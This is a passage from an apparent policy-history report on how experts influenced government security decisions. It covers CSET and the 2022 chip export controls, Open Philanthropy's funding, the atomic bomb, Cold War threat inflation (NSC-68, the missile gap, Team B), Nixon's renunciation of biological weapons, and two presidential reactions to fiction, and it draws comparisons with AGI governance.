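Any difference RAND made was also short-lived, at least formally, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Trump's team was close to adopting many Biden-era AI policies, but the team could have been responding to the same problem rather than to RAND's work.

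### CSET and the chip controls of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes four connected measures. China could no longer buy the most powerful AI chips or have its own designs for such chips made abroad. It also lost access to US equipment for making advanced chips and to US components for building its own equipment. Companies could apply for a license to sell the chips, but officials said they would refuse by default.

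CSET opened in 2019 and began arguing for controls on chipmaking equipment in 2020. Its main author on the subject, Saif Khan, made the case to the Senate in March 2021 and joined the National Security Council the next month. Matheny, who had urged Congress in 2020 to seek such controls together with allies, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Buchanan also came from CSET, and Semafor, as cited by the Washington Examiner, called him one of the key architects of Biden's chip restrictions. The timing is also consistent with influence, since CSET's papers came out well before the restrictions.

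The 2022 rules match the earlier proposal closely on chipmaking equipment but less closely on chips. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), by Khan and Carrick Flynn, proposed denying China the equipment so that it would have to keep buying chips from democracies, which could then refuse particular military or repressive users. The 2022 rules cut off everyone in China from the most powerful chips. They were also stricter than the advice of the AI commission on which Matheny had served, which had called for staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Either the former CSET people had changed their minds in office or other officials wanted something tougher.

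Those other officials had their own reasons. CSIS notes that in 2015 the Obama administration blocked sales of high-end Intel chips to Chinese military supercomputing centers, and that the buyers got them anyway through shell companies. China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military made it hard to block military sales without also blocking civilian ones. In 2018, before CSET existed, the first Trump administration began pressing the Netherlands to stop the sale of an advanced chipmaking machine to China, and in 2020 it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from chips made with US technology. By September 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was saying publicly that the United States needed as large a lead as possible.

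It is plausible that an administration wanting tough controls still needed to know which machines and components to restrict, and that CSET had done this work when few others had. This would fit Kingdon's picture of specialists who prepare a proposal and wait for a window. But outsiders have not seen the drafts. Buchanan says he answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and the White House may have picked people from CSET because it already liked their views.

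There is strong evidence that ideas CSET's former staff brought with them made it into the controls, and moderate evidence that ideas from its published papers did. The evidence that the controls would have been designed differently without CSET is also moderate, though somewhat stronger than in RAND's case because fewer people had done the technical work. There is weak evidence that Biden would not have restricted chip exports at all without CSET.

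### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded both institutions. It gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries about AI causing a catastrophe. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of CSET's funding at the time. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity.

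It also provided about $3 million to start the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work in Congress, agencies and think tanks. By October 2023 Horizon had fellows with the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation. The Washington Examiner later counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The charity adviser Founders Pledge says in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had completed the fellowship by the time of writing went on to policy or public service jobs.

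Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on rules that could affect their funder's interests, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias and privacy, and that licensing would protect the biggest companies. Cruz went further in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, accusing large AI companies of influencing the administration's policy "from the inside".

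Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for their beliefs about AI and doesn't steer them to particular offices. In a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy invited applicants who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but said they needn't hold any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy denied any financial motive and argued that rules on frontier models would mainly burden rich companies. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth $500 million, to his charity. RAND and CSET said that donors don't control their findings.

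Cruz's version is the weakest. In his letter to RAND, he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and he describes nearly all of RAND's 2023 money as being for AI when most of it was for biosecurity. The companies also did not all want what the foundation's grantees wanted. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, while Alstott was promoting it.

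A better version of the charge is that donors influence policy through whom they fund, without giving anyone orders. As even the Washington Examiner acknowledges, donors usually fund people who already agree with them. Their salaries then give those people time to become the experts whom officials call. Two of the three witnesses at the September 2023 hearing worked for institutions with large Open Philanthropy grants. Replacing either witness with the other might have changed little, but without the foundation the panel might have included no one like them. A donor can therefore have more counterfactual influence than any one of the analysts it pays. The counterargument is that Washington was badly short of technical staff, and officials might have relied more on company lobbyists without Horizon and CSET.

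The staffing channel has since grown. In July 2026 Horizon was recruiting experienced people for executive branch offices that work on AI security, with salaries starting at $170,000 (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Cruz's complaint about secrecy is better supported. Agencies don't have to report staff borrowed under the 1970 law to the government's personnel office, so outsiders often can't find out who had access when officials wrote a policy.

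## How scientists persuaded governments to build the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the case people most often compare with AGI. Physicists persuaded first Britain and then the United States that a bomb was possible and that Germany might build one first. The physicists had much less say in what the two governments did with it.

In London in 1933, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, could make an atom release two more neutrons, those could do the same to other atoms, and the energy released would multiply. Szilard saw that this could make a bomb, but he knew of no atom that behaved this way. He patented the idea in 1934 and gave the patent to the British navy to keep it secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that Szilard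 mainly hoped the patent would interest the authorities. It didn't, and Wellerstein thinks the authorities had fair reason to see him as something of a crank, since no experiment supported his idea.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, a process called fission, and Szilard realized that uranium might be the material he needed. He asked other physicists not to publish anything about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused, and in April 1939 his team published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. Germany held a secret meeting on fission a week later. Grace later studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that the French paper led several powers to start nuclear programs.

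### The Einstein letter

Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939. Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. He pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and asked the US government to support research.

Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, agreed to deliver the letter. He feared that the president would overlook it, so he waited until he could present it in person on October 11, according to the Library of Congress (2020). Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the cost, but Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next day, according to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*. Roosevelt set up a board with members from the Bureau of Standards, the Army and the Navy, as he told Einstein on October 19, and the physicists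 received $6,000.

On the ladder of priority described earlier, this put the government on the second rung, with almost nothing on the third, and it stayed there for a long time. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) puts US spending at $15 million in the three years after the letter and about $1.8 billion in the next three. The committee paid for experiments to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible. By 1941, US officials had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran much of the government's war research, also worried that the work would produce only a source of power.

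### The MAUD report

The argument that changed Bush's mind came from Britain. A French physicist had estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of natural uranium if it were a bare sphere, far too heavy for any aircraft. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists, calculated how much a bomb would need if fast neutrons drove the reaction in nearly pure uranium-235, the type that splits most readily and makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Their answer was a pound or two, which was too low, but it made a bomb seem feasible.

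The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to check whether an atomic bomb was feasible. Its members wrote that they had started with "more skepticism than belief", but their report concluded that a bomb was practicable and would probably be decisive, and estimated what building one would take (MAUD Committee, 1941). Ord's figures for the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and for the plants that made its uranium, show how far off those estimates were.

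| | MAUD estimate | Actual US result |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the bomb | 25 pounds | About 140 pounds |
| Explosive force | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons of TNT |
| Cost of the uranium plant | £5 million (about $20 million) | At least $870 million |
| First bomb | Material ready by the end of 1943 | Summer 1945 |

The MAUD report was wrong about the cost by a factor of more than 40, but it correctly concluded that a country could build a bomb before the war ended and that an aircraft could carry it, which was what mattered to officials. Einstein's letter had said that a bomb was conceivable. The MAUD report also described a method for extracting the uranium and a way to set the bomb off, so officials who read it could see what to buy.

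The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* says that the British scientists had high credibility with Bush, Roosevelt and James Conant, the president of Harvard, who worked with Bush. Conant had wanted to shelve uranium work until after the war. But in September 1941 he said he now had plans before him for "a definite, highly effective weapon", and that if anyone was going to make it, "we must do it first" (reprinted by the Nuclear Museum, 2014).

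Even so, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the US uranium committee, filed away his copy of the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the US to find out why nobody had replied. He won over the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who pressed the case in Washington. Bush had already received a draft through his London office in July. On October 9, 1941, two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, he took the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible but not to start production without permission, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. A US scientific panel confirmed the main conclusions in November. In 1942 the Army took over what became the Manhattan Project, which at its peak in 1944 used 0.4% of US national income and employed about 125,000 people.

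### Who made the difference

The Einstein letter easily passes the tests of timing and access, and there is strong evidence that it led to the committee of 1939, but only weak evidence that it changed when the United States got the bomb. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, notes that Roosevelt had heard about fission before the letter and that a similar committee might have started anyway. Grace likewise found that the committee did not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The official history gives the letter more credit, calling Roosevelt's response the first of many decisions that led to the Manhattan Project, which is true as chronology. Wellerstein also acknowledges that the committee may have kept some scientists working on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work.

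There is strong evidence that the MAUD report influenced the US decision to build the bomb. It went straight to the people who made the decision, and US reviewers who had studied the same question shortly before had reached much less encouraging conclusions. Lawrence was already pushing for faster work, so the United States might well have reached the same conclusion later without the report. But the first bombs were ready only weeks before Japan surrendered, so the war could have ended without them if the work had been delayed by even a few months.

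The letter is also famous because the government publicized it after the war, slipping it into many early copies of its official report on the bomb. Wellerstein suggests that the support of Einstein, a known pacifist, helped to justify what the government had done.

### The race with Germany

Nearly everyone who pushed for the bomb feared that Germany would build one. *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* argued that no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply was the threat of a similar one. The fear was reasonable in 1940. Germany had discovered fission and started a military program early. It had also devoted much of a leading Berlin institute to uranium research and was buying up heavy water, which is useful in reactors.

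But in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash program. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) explains that the physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that Germany needed the labor and materials elsewhere. Germany was also short of scientists. About half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others cited before 1933 had emigrated, and some were working for the Allies.

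The US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of its project that September, so almost all of the US money was spent after Germany had dropped out of the race. Ord notes that the Allies spied remarkably little on the German program, although they took it seriously enough to sabotage its heavy water supply in Norway. They got good evidence about the program only in November 1944, when a US intelligence mission called Alsos captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

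Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 after hearing that there was no German bomb to deter. Officials pressed him not to tell his colleagues why. He was the only scientist to resign for this reason, though others at the laboratory could have learned what he knew. The project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, although Japan had never been the reason for building them. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, "I would have done nothing".

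Belfield sees this as a warning for AI researchers. He compares Szilard to Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who later worked to close a nonexistent missile gap with the Soviet Union, and fears that people worried about AGI will one day call for a sprint against a rival who isn't sprinting. He thinks scientists' advocacy may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. That can be true even if Wellerstein is right about the letter, because Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant were advocates too. But Belfield's timeline gives Szilard too much credit by describing the 1939 letter as a call for a Manhattan Project, when the letter asked for much less.

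One critic replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight, because in 1941 nobody could rule out that Hitler would get the bomb first, and that outcome was bad enough to justify racing even if it was unlikely. Belfield largely accepts this and says the scientists were arguably right at the time. Another reader pointed out that states also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. Belfield himself mentions that US analysts expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years. He and the first critic later co-wrote *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*.

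The decision to start the project is easy to defend, but it is harder to excuse how little the Allies did to check their main assumption, when checking would have cost a tiny fraction of what the project did. It is also hard to excuse how little the answer affected the project once they had it. By late 1944 the project had its own staff, factories and deadlines, and officials had other uses in mind for the bomb.

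The effort to beat Germany also helped the Soviet Union. A Soviet spy in London passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists were first reading it. Soviet physicists also guessed that the United States was working on a bomb when well-known scientists stopped appearing in the journals. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program one or two years.

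### Persuading and steering

Szilard influenced how scientists handled dangerous results by getting Fermi to withhold a finding that graphite works well in reactors. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on scarce heavy water instead. Grace judged that Szilard's secrecy efforts probably slowed the German program, though this may not have mattered much because the program was so far behind. Soviet scientists had published the correct result for graphite, but the Germans seem not to have noticed.

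Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution. It began as an agreement among physicists and became, in stages, military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. By 1943 it was a means of keeping scientists like Szilard out of decisions.

In October 1941 Roosevelt limited decisions about bomb policy to a handful of people, including Bush, Conant and the secretary of war, and Bush told the other scientists not to discuss policy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed to Roosevelt that the Soviet Union be told about the bomb before it was used, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Winston Churchill rejected the idea, and that September he and Roosevelt agreed to keep the secret and have Bohr watched.

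Szilard tried again in May 1945 with James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes said that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. In June a group of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, and warned of an arms race. The government classified the Franck Report top secret. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full surrender terms and still refused to surrender. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves and other officers made every effort to keep the petition from Truman, and he never saw it.

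Scientists still had some influence in 1945. Four of them, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, sat on an official panel that considered a demonstration of the bomb and decided that it wouldn't work. The panel advised using the bomb, which suited the officials who had asked for its advice. In 1939 the government had needed scientists to tell it that a bomb might be possible, but by 1945 it had the bomb and could choose which scientists to listen to.

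Bush had far better access to government than Szilard, but he also failed to steer its policy. In September 1945 he urged Truman to seek international control, arguing that the alternative was a secret arms race. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, much of which Oppenheimer wrote, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of it to the United Nations that June. Baruch added punishments for violators that no country could veto, and under his plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks were deadlocked by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

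*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several studies that attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing hostility between the powers, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and US domestic politics. According to one, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in US dominance. Baruch's changes made the plan easier to refuse, but the original version would probably have failed too, because Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima.

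### Where the comparison with AGI holds

Hatz found 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI. The comparison holds best for the early years, when a few experts saw a danger that officials did not and nobody knew how much the bomb would cost or how long it would take to build. A specific estimate from trusted people moved officials much more than a famous name did, and there is no obvious reason to expect otherwise for AGI.

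An AGI project would probably also struggle to keep secrets, as the atomic bomb project did. Ord argues that even a project as secure as Los Alamos would lose key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. A developer that planned to build AGI first and use its lead to make it safe might therefore have little time to do so.

The fear of losing control of AI has a partial parallel in the bomb's history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it couldn't. They were right, but Ord objects that a few scientists checked this in secret, on behalf of everyone, while their own country badly wanted the weapon.

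The comparison is weaker once a government has been persuaded. The bomb had one main purpose, and ordinary people lost nothing when the state kept it to itself. AI is a general technology that businesses and households already use, so restricting it means taking away something they value. Inspectors can look for uranium and the huge plants that process it. Advanced chips are physical too, but they are harder to detect, and the nuclear case has no parallel to the release of a model's weights. The proposals for international control also came after Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, whereas governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

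The other large difference is who pays. No private company would have built the bomb in the 1940s, so whether it existed by 1945 depended on persuading a government. Private investors are already funding companies that are trying to build AGI, and those companies may succeed even if officials never take an interest. Someone who warns a government about AGI is therefore less likely than Szilard or Oliphant to be the reason it gets built, though the warning could still speed up the work or put it under military control. Proposals for an AGI "Manhattan Project" often overlook this difference. Roosevelt's government controlled the bomb from the start because it had paid for the laboratories and factories, whereas a government that wanted similar control over AGI would have to take it from existing companies.

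## Security warnings that exaggerated a threat, and warnings that led to restraint

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1940 were mistaken, but they did not do this. The Watson Institute's *Threat Inflation, Russian Military Weakness, and the Resulting Nuclear Paradox* (2022) blames threat inflation for disastrous and needlessly expensive decisions in US foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that writers use the term for several different things. An analyst may be honestly mistaken, may plan for the worst case out of caution, or may exaggerate to win an argument, and these all look the same if the danger never appears. Telling them apart requires comparing the warning with what people knew at the time as well as with what happened later.

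Three US cases from the Cold War are good tests. Paul Nitze, who worked on nuclear policy from the 1940s to the 1980s, took part in all three.

### NSC-68

On January 31, 1950, President Truman ordered a review of US aims in peace and war. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb the previous August, and the Communists had since won in China. Nitze, who ran the State Department's planning staff, led the drafting of the resulting paper, NSC-68. NSC-68 described a struggle between freedom and slavery and called for a rapid build-up of strength.

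Nitze kept the draft of NSC-68 away from the secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, who had promised Truman to hold spending down. Johnson learned of it on the morning of a meeting in March, refused to hear the conclusions and walked out. By then Nitze had won over the military services' representatives, and the paper reached Truman on April 7. James Graham Wilson's biography of Nitze, *America's Cold Warrior* (2024), reports that the drafters thought the United States should spend about $50 billion a year on security but left the figure out. Nitze later admitted that other officials would never have agreed to a paper that included it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson's memoirs, in which he wrote that the purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'".

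Truman didn't want to spend the money, so he asked for a study of the cost. On June 25, North Korea invaded South Korea. Truman approved NSC-68 on September 30. He had proposed $13 billion for defense in the 1951 fiscal year, but the government spent $58 billion.

The Korean War opened a policy window in Kingdon's sense, and it would have raised military spending even without NSC-68. But much of the money had little to do with Korea. Truman asked for $4 billion in military aid, most of it for Europe. According to the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III*, after China entered the war, officials drew up budgets to carry out the NSC-68 program in full and ahead of schedule. There is moderate evidence that NSC-68 influenced what the money bought, but only weak evidence that spending would have stayed low without it.

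NSC-68 predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and treated that as the year of greatest danger. Later estimates put the real number at about 150. The figure of 200 came from an agreed intelligence estimate, so Nitze didn't invent it. The paper's treatment of Soviet intentions is harder to defend. According to Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, the CIA had judged that even 200 bombs wouldn't necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. NSC-68 ignored this judgment, and the CIA dropped it under pressure two months later.

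In Nitze's favor, he had listed Korea that February among the places where Moscow might test the United States, and Stalin did approve the invasion. Historians still disagree about whether Nitze exaggerated the Soviet threat overall. But even if part of the warning was right, the drafters engaged in threat inflation when they chose their language to win support for a budget they were hiding and left out a relevant assessment that didn't help their case.

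### The Gaither report and the missile gap

In April 1957 the National Security Council authorized a study of fallout shelters. More than 90 people worked on it or advised it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The study's first chairman was Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation. Partly through Nitze's efforts, the study grew into a critique of the whole US defense against nuclear attack.

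The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. On November 7 the Gaither committee briefed President Eisenhower. Its *Gaither Report* (1957) warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and that US bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable" to them. Eisenhower showed little enthusiasm and never accepted the expensive national shelter program the committee wanted. The Washington Post published an account of the secret report in December.

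The committee was right that the bombers were vulnerable. They stood close together at a few bases, and the warning system couldn't guarantee enough time to get them into the air. Nitze later credited the report with getting the administration to fix this, and with the new missiles that followed. According to Wilson, the United States had its first Atlas missiles and its first Polaris submarine by the end of Eisenhower's term. But Atlas had held top priority since 1955 and the Navy had started Polaris in 1956, so the committee can at most have sped them up.

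The missile gap was a separate claim, that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States. It came mainly from the intelligence agencies. Garthoff's figures compare their forecasts with what the Soviet Union deployed.

| Date and source of forecast | Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957, all agencies | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960, all agencies | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
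| December 1960, Air Force | Up to 950 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| June 1961, all agencies | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1964, all agencies | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

The early errors came from a shortage of facts and a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts believed that an underestimate could mean defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defense. Garthoff objects that this reasoning treated Soviet plans as fixed, when Soviet leaders might be reacting to what the United States built. An exaggerated estimate could therefore help create the threat it described.

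A shortage of facts doesn't excuse all of the exaggeration. Army and Navy intelligence saw the same evidence as the Air Force and consistently gave much lower, more accurate numbers. When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Army, the Navy and the CIA suspected technical trouble, while the Air Force took it as a sign that the missiles were ready. The Air Force also stood to get most of the new US missiles.

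John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Nitze contributed material for his speeches. Eisenhower had reasons to doubt the gap, including photographs from secret spy flights, but he couldn't make them public. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of ICBMs. Kennedy's administration had already asked for more missiles, and it still built 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

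Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst whom Belfield compared to Szilard, described this period in his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). He and his colleagues worked long hours on how to keep a Soviet surprise attack from succeeding. He wrote that he didn't join RAND's retirement plan because he doubted he would live to collect. In the fall of 1961 he learned of the new estimate, and that the United States was ahead in ICBMs by about ten to one. Ellsberg was sincere and had a high security clearance, but the problem he had been working on did not exist in the form he imagined. He came to believe his work had helped justify the build-up.

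As the last row of the table shows, after the embarrassment of the missile gap the agencies underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. They did so for most of the 1960s because they assumed it would want only enough to deter an attack. People who remembered those forecasts had a fair reason to distrust the agencies in the 1970s.

### Team B

In August 1975 President Gerald Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers complained that the official estimates were too low and wanted a rival team to examine the same evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. There were three rival panels. The one usually called "Team B" studied Soviet aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, and its members included Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz.

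The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The official estimates moved toward this view and carried it to the White House, and a leak to the press made it public. The Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* describes the leak as a failed attempt to hurt Jimmy Carter in the 1976 election. Wilson dates the leak to after Carter's victory and thinks the aim was to push whoever became president toward a harder line.

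Nitze and others carried on the argument through a pressure group, the Committee on the Present Danger. They warned of a "window of vulnerability" in the 1980s, a period before new US missiles were ready when Soviet missiles could supposedly destroy nearly all US land-based missiles in their silos. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made such warnings more persuasive. Carter had begun to raise defense spending, and Ronald Reagan, a member of the committee, raised it much further after he took office in 1981. The build-up included the MX and Trident II missiles and, later, research on missile defense.

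Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War make it possible to check the missile claims. A missile in a hardened silo survives unless a warhead lands close to it, so the claims depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Pavel Podvig, 2008) compares the US estimates with the actual figures. Before Team B, US intelligence thought the newest Soviet missiles would typically miss by about 470 meters. Afterward it lowered this to about 400 meters. The true figure was 650 to 700 meters, so the original estimate already overstated the missiles' accuracy, and the revision overstated it further.

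Podvig adds that this change was small in itself. The agencies also mistook improved versions of existing missiles for a new generation and estimated that they would miss their targets by 220 to 280 meters, when tests showed about 400. In 1981 the agencies reported that a Soviet strike could destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman silos. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union barely reached that ability in 1991.

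Other claims also failed:

- Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Soviet Union had about 235.
- It described the Soviet economy as large and growing, when growth was slowing badly.
- It found no evidence of a new Soviet way to detect submarines without sound, and suggested that the system might already be in use.

The last of these is the clearest case of inflation, because no evidence could have counted against it.

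The record on Soviet intentions is more mixed. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* presents a 1995 study by a Pentagon contractor, in which former Soviet officials said that Soviet leaders supported preparations to fight a nuclear war but understood it would be a catastrophe. Team B had seen the preparations and wrongly inferred that Soviet leaders believed they could win such a war.

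The reference article *Team B* quotes Garthoff's later verdict that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong. That is a little harsh, because the panel had found a real weakness in the agencies' methods, although its own methods had a worse one. An internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic" and said the panel gave little documentation. But it agreed that analysts made too little effort to understand how Soviet planners thought. Garthoff himself blames some of the mistakes of the 1960s on analysts who assumed that Moscow shared US priorities.

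### Meselson and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Many accounts credit Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who thought the weapons added nothing to US security. He argued that by developing them, the United States would show poorer countries and terrorists a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

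The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) gives the tidiest account. Nixon asked his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to look into the matter. Kissinger ran into Meselson, a former Harvard colleague, at an airport, heard his objections and took them to the National Security Council, which overwhelmingly agreed.

Meselson did have access to policymakers. The introduction to his account, *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, records that he had helped collect about 5,000 scientists' signatures on a petition against such weapons, and that he briefed senators in a closed session on April 30, 1969. He also sent papers to Kissinger. But he was one of several people pushing for a change in policy. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress had begun to ask questions.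 Nixon's secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, wanted a review. When it began in May 1969, the State Department, the president's science advisers and the Pentagon's own analysts all contributed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the main opponents of giving up the weapons.

Jonathan Tucker, a historian of biological weapons, suggests two further motives in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. One was criticism of the US use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which made a gesture attractive. The other was fear that hostile countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret US trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale, so on this view the government was deliberately misleading when it said publicly that they had little military value. It would have been playing down a danger in order to reduce it, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

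Meselson has a stronger claim to have influenced a smaller decision, the one on toxins. The 1969 announcement left it unclear whether the ban covered these poisons, which living things make but chemists can also produce. Meselson wrote a paper on the question for Kissinger, and in February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins too. Other advisers recommended the same thing, so Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* goes too far in saying that Nixon ended military toxin research because of Meselson alone. There is strong evidence that Meselson's arguments entered the review, moderate evidence that he affected the toxin decision, and weak evidence that Nixon would have kept biological weapons without him.

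The decision led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program. In 1979 anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. For years Meselson found the official Soviet explanation of tainted meat plausible, though he later led the investigation that disproved it. His warning about the weapons was sound, but people who argue for restraint can underestimate a rival, which is the opposite of Team B's error.

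### "WarGames" and Reagan's computer security directive

In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer and telecommunications security. The journalist Fred Kaplan made this story famous in his history of cyber war (2016).

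The sequence is accurate, but the warning began before the film. /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* notes that Willis Ware had been warning about computer security for more than a decade. Ware was an engineer at RAND and had led a Pentagon study of computer security that reported in 1970. According to Kaplan, the screenwriters called Ware to ask whether their plot was plausible, and he told them it was. Ware's reports had changed little, but his warning reached the president through two writers who wanted a realistic film.

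The government had already been working on part of the problem. President Carter had issued a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, which NSDD-145 replaced. In the summer of 1983, young people from Milwaukee broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos laboratory, and those break-ins would have drawn attention even without the film. The evidence is strong that the film prompted Reagan's question, moderate that it made the directive come sooner, and weak that there would have been no such policy without the film.

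The directive's main author, Donald Latham, was a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA. It put that agency in charge of protecting computers across the country. Many members of Congress didn't want a secretive spy agency supervising civilian databases, so in 1987 Congress passed a law that gave the National Bureau of Standards the job of setting standards for most civilian government systems. The film's plot was far-fetched, but it dramatized a real weakness that remained after politicians lost interest.

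### "The Cobra Event" and Clinton's biodefense program

In Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997), a terrorist releases an engineered virus in New York. President Bill Clinton read it and asked officials how realistic it was. On April 10, 1998, he met with outside experts and cabinet members at the White House. The National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) lists the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the geneticist Craig Venter among those present. That spring Clinton ordered a broader program against terrorism, and Congress provided $51 million to start a national stockpile of drugs and vaccines.

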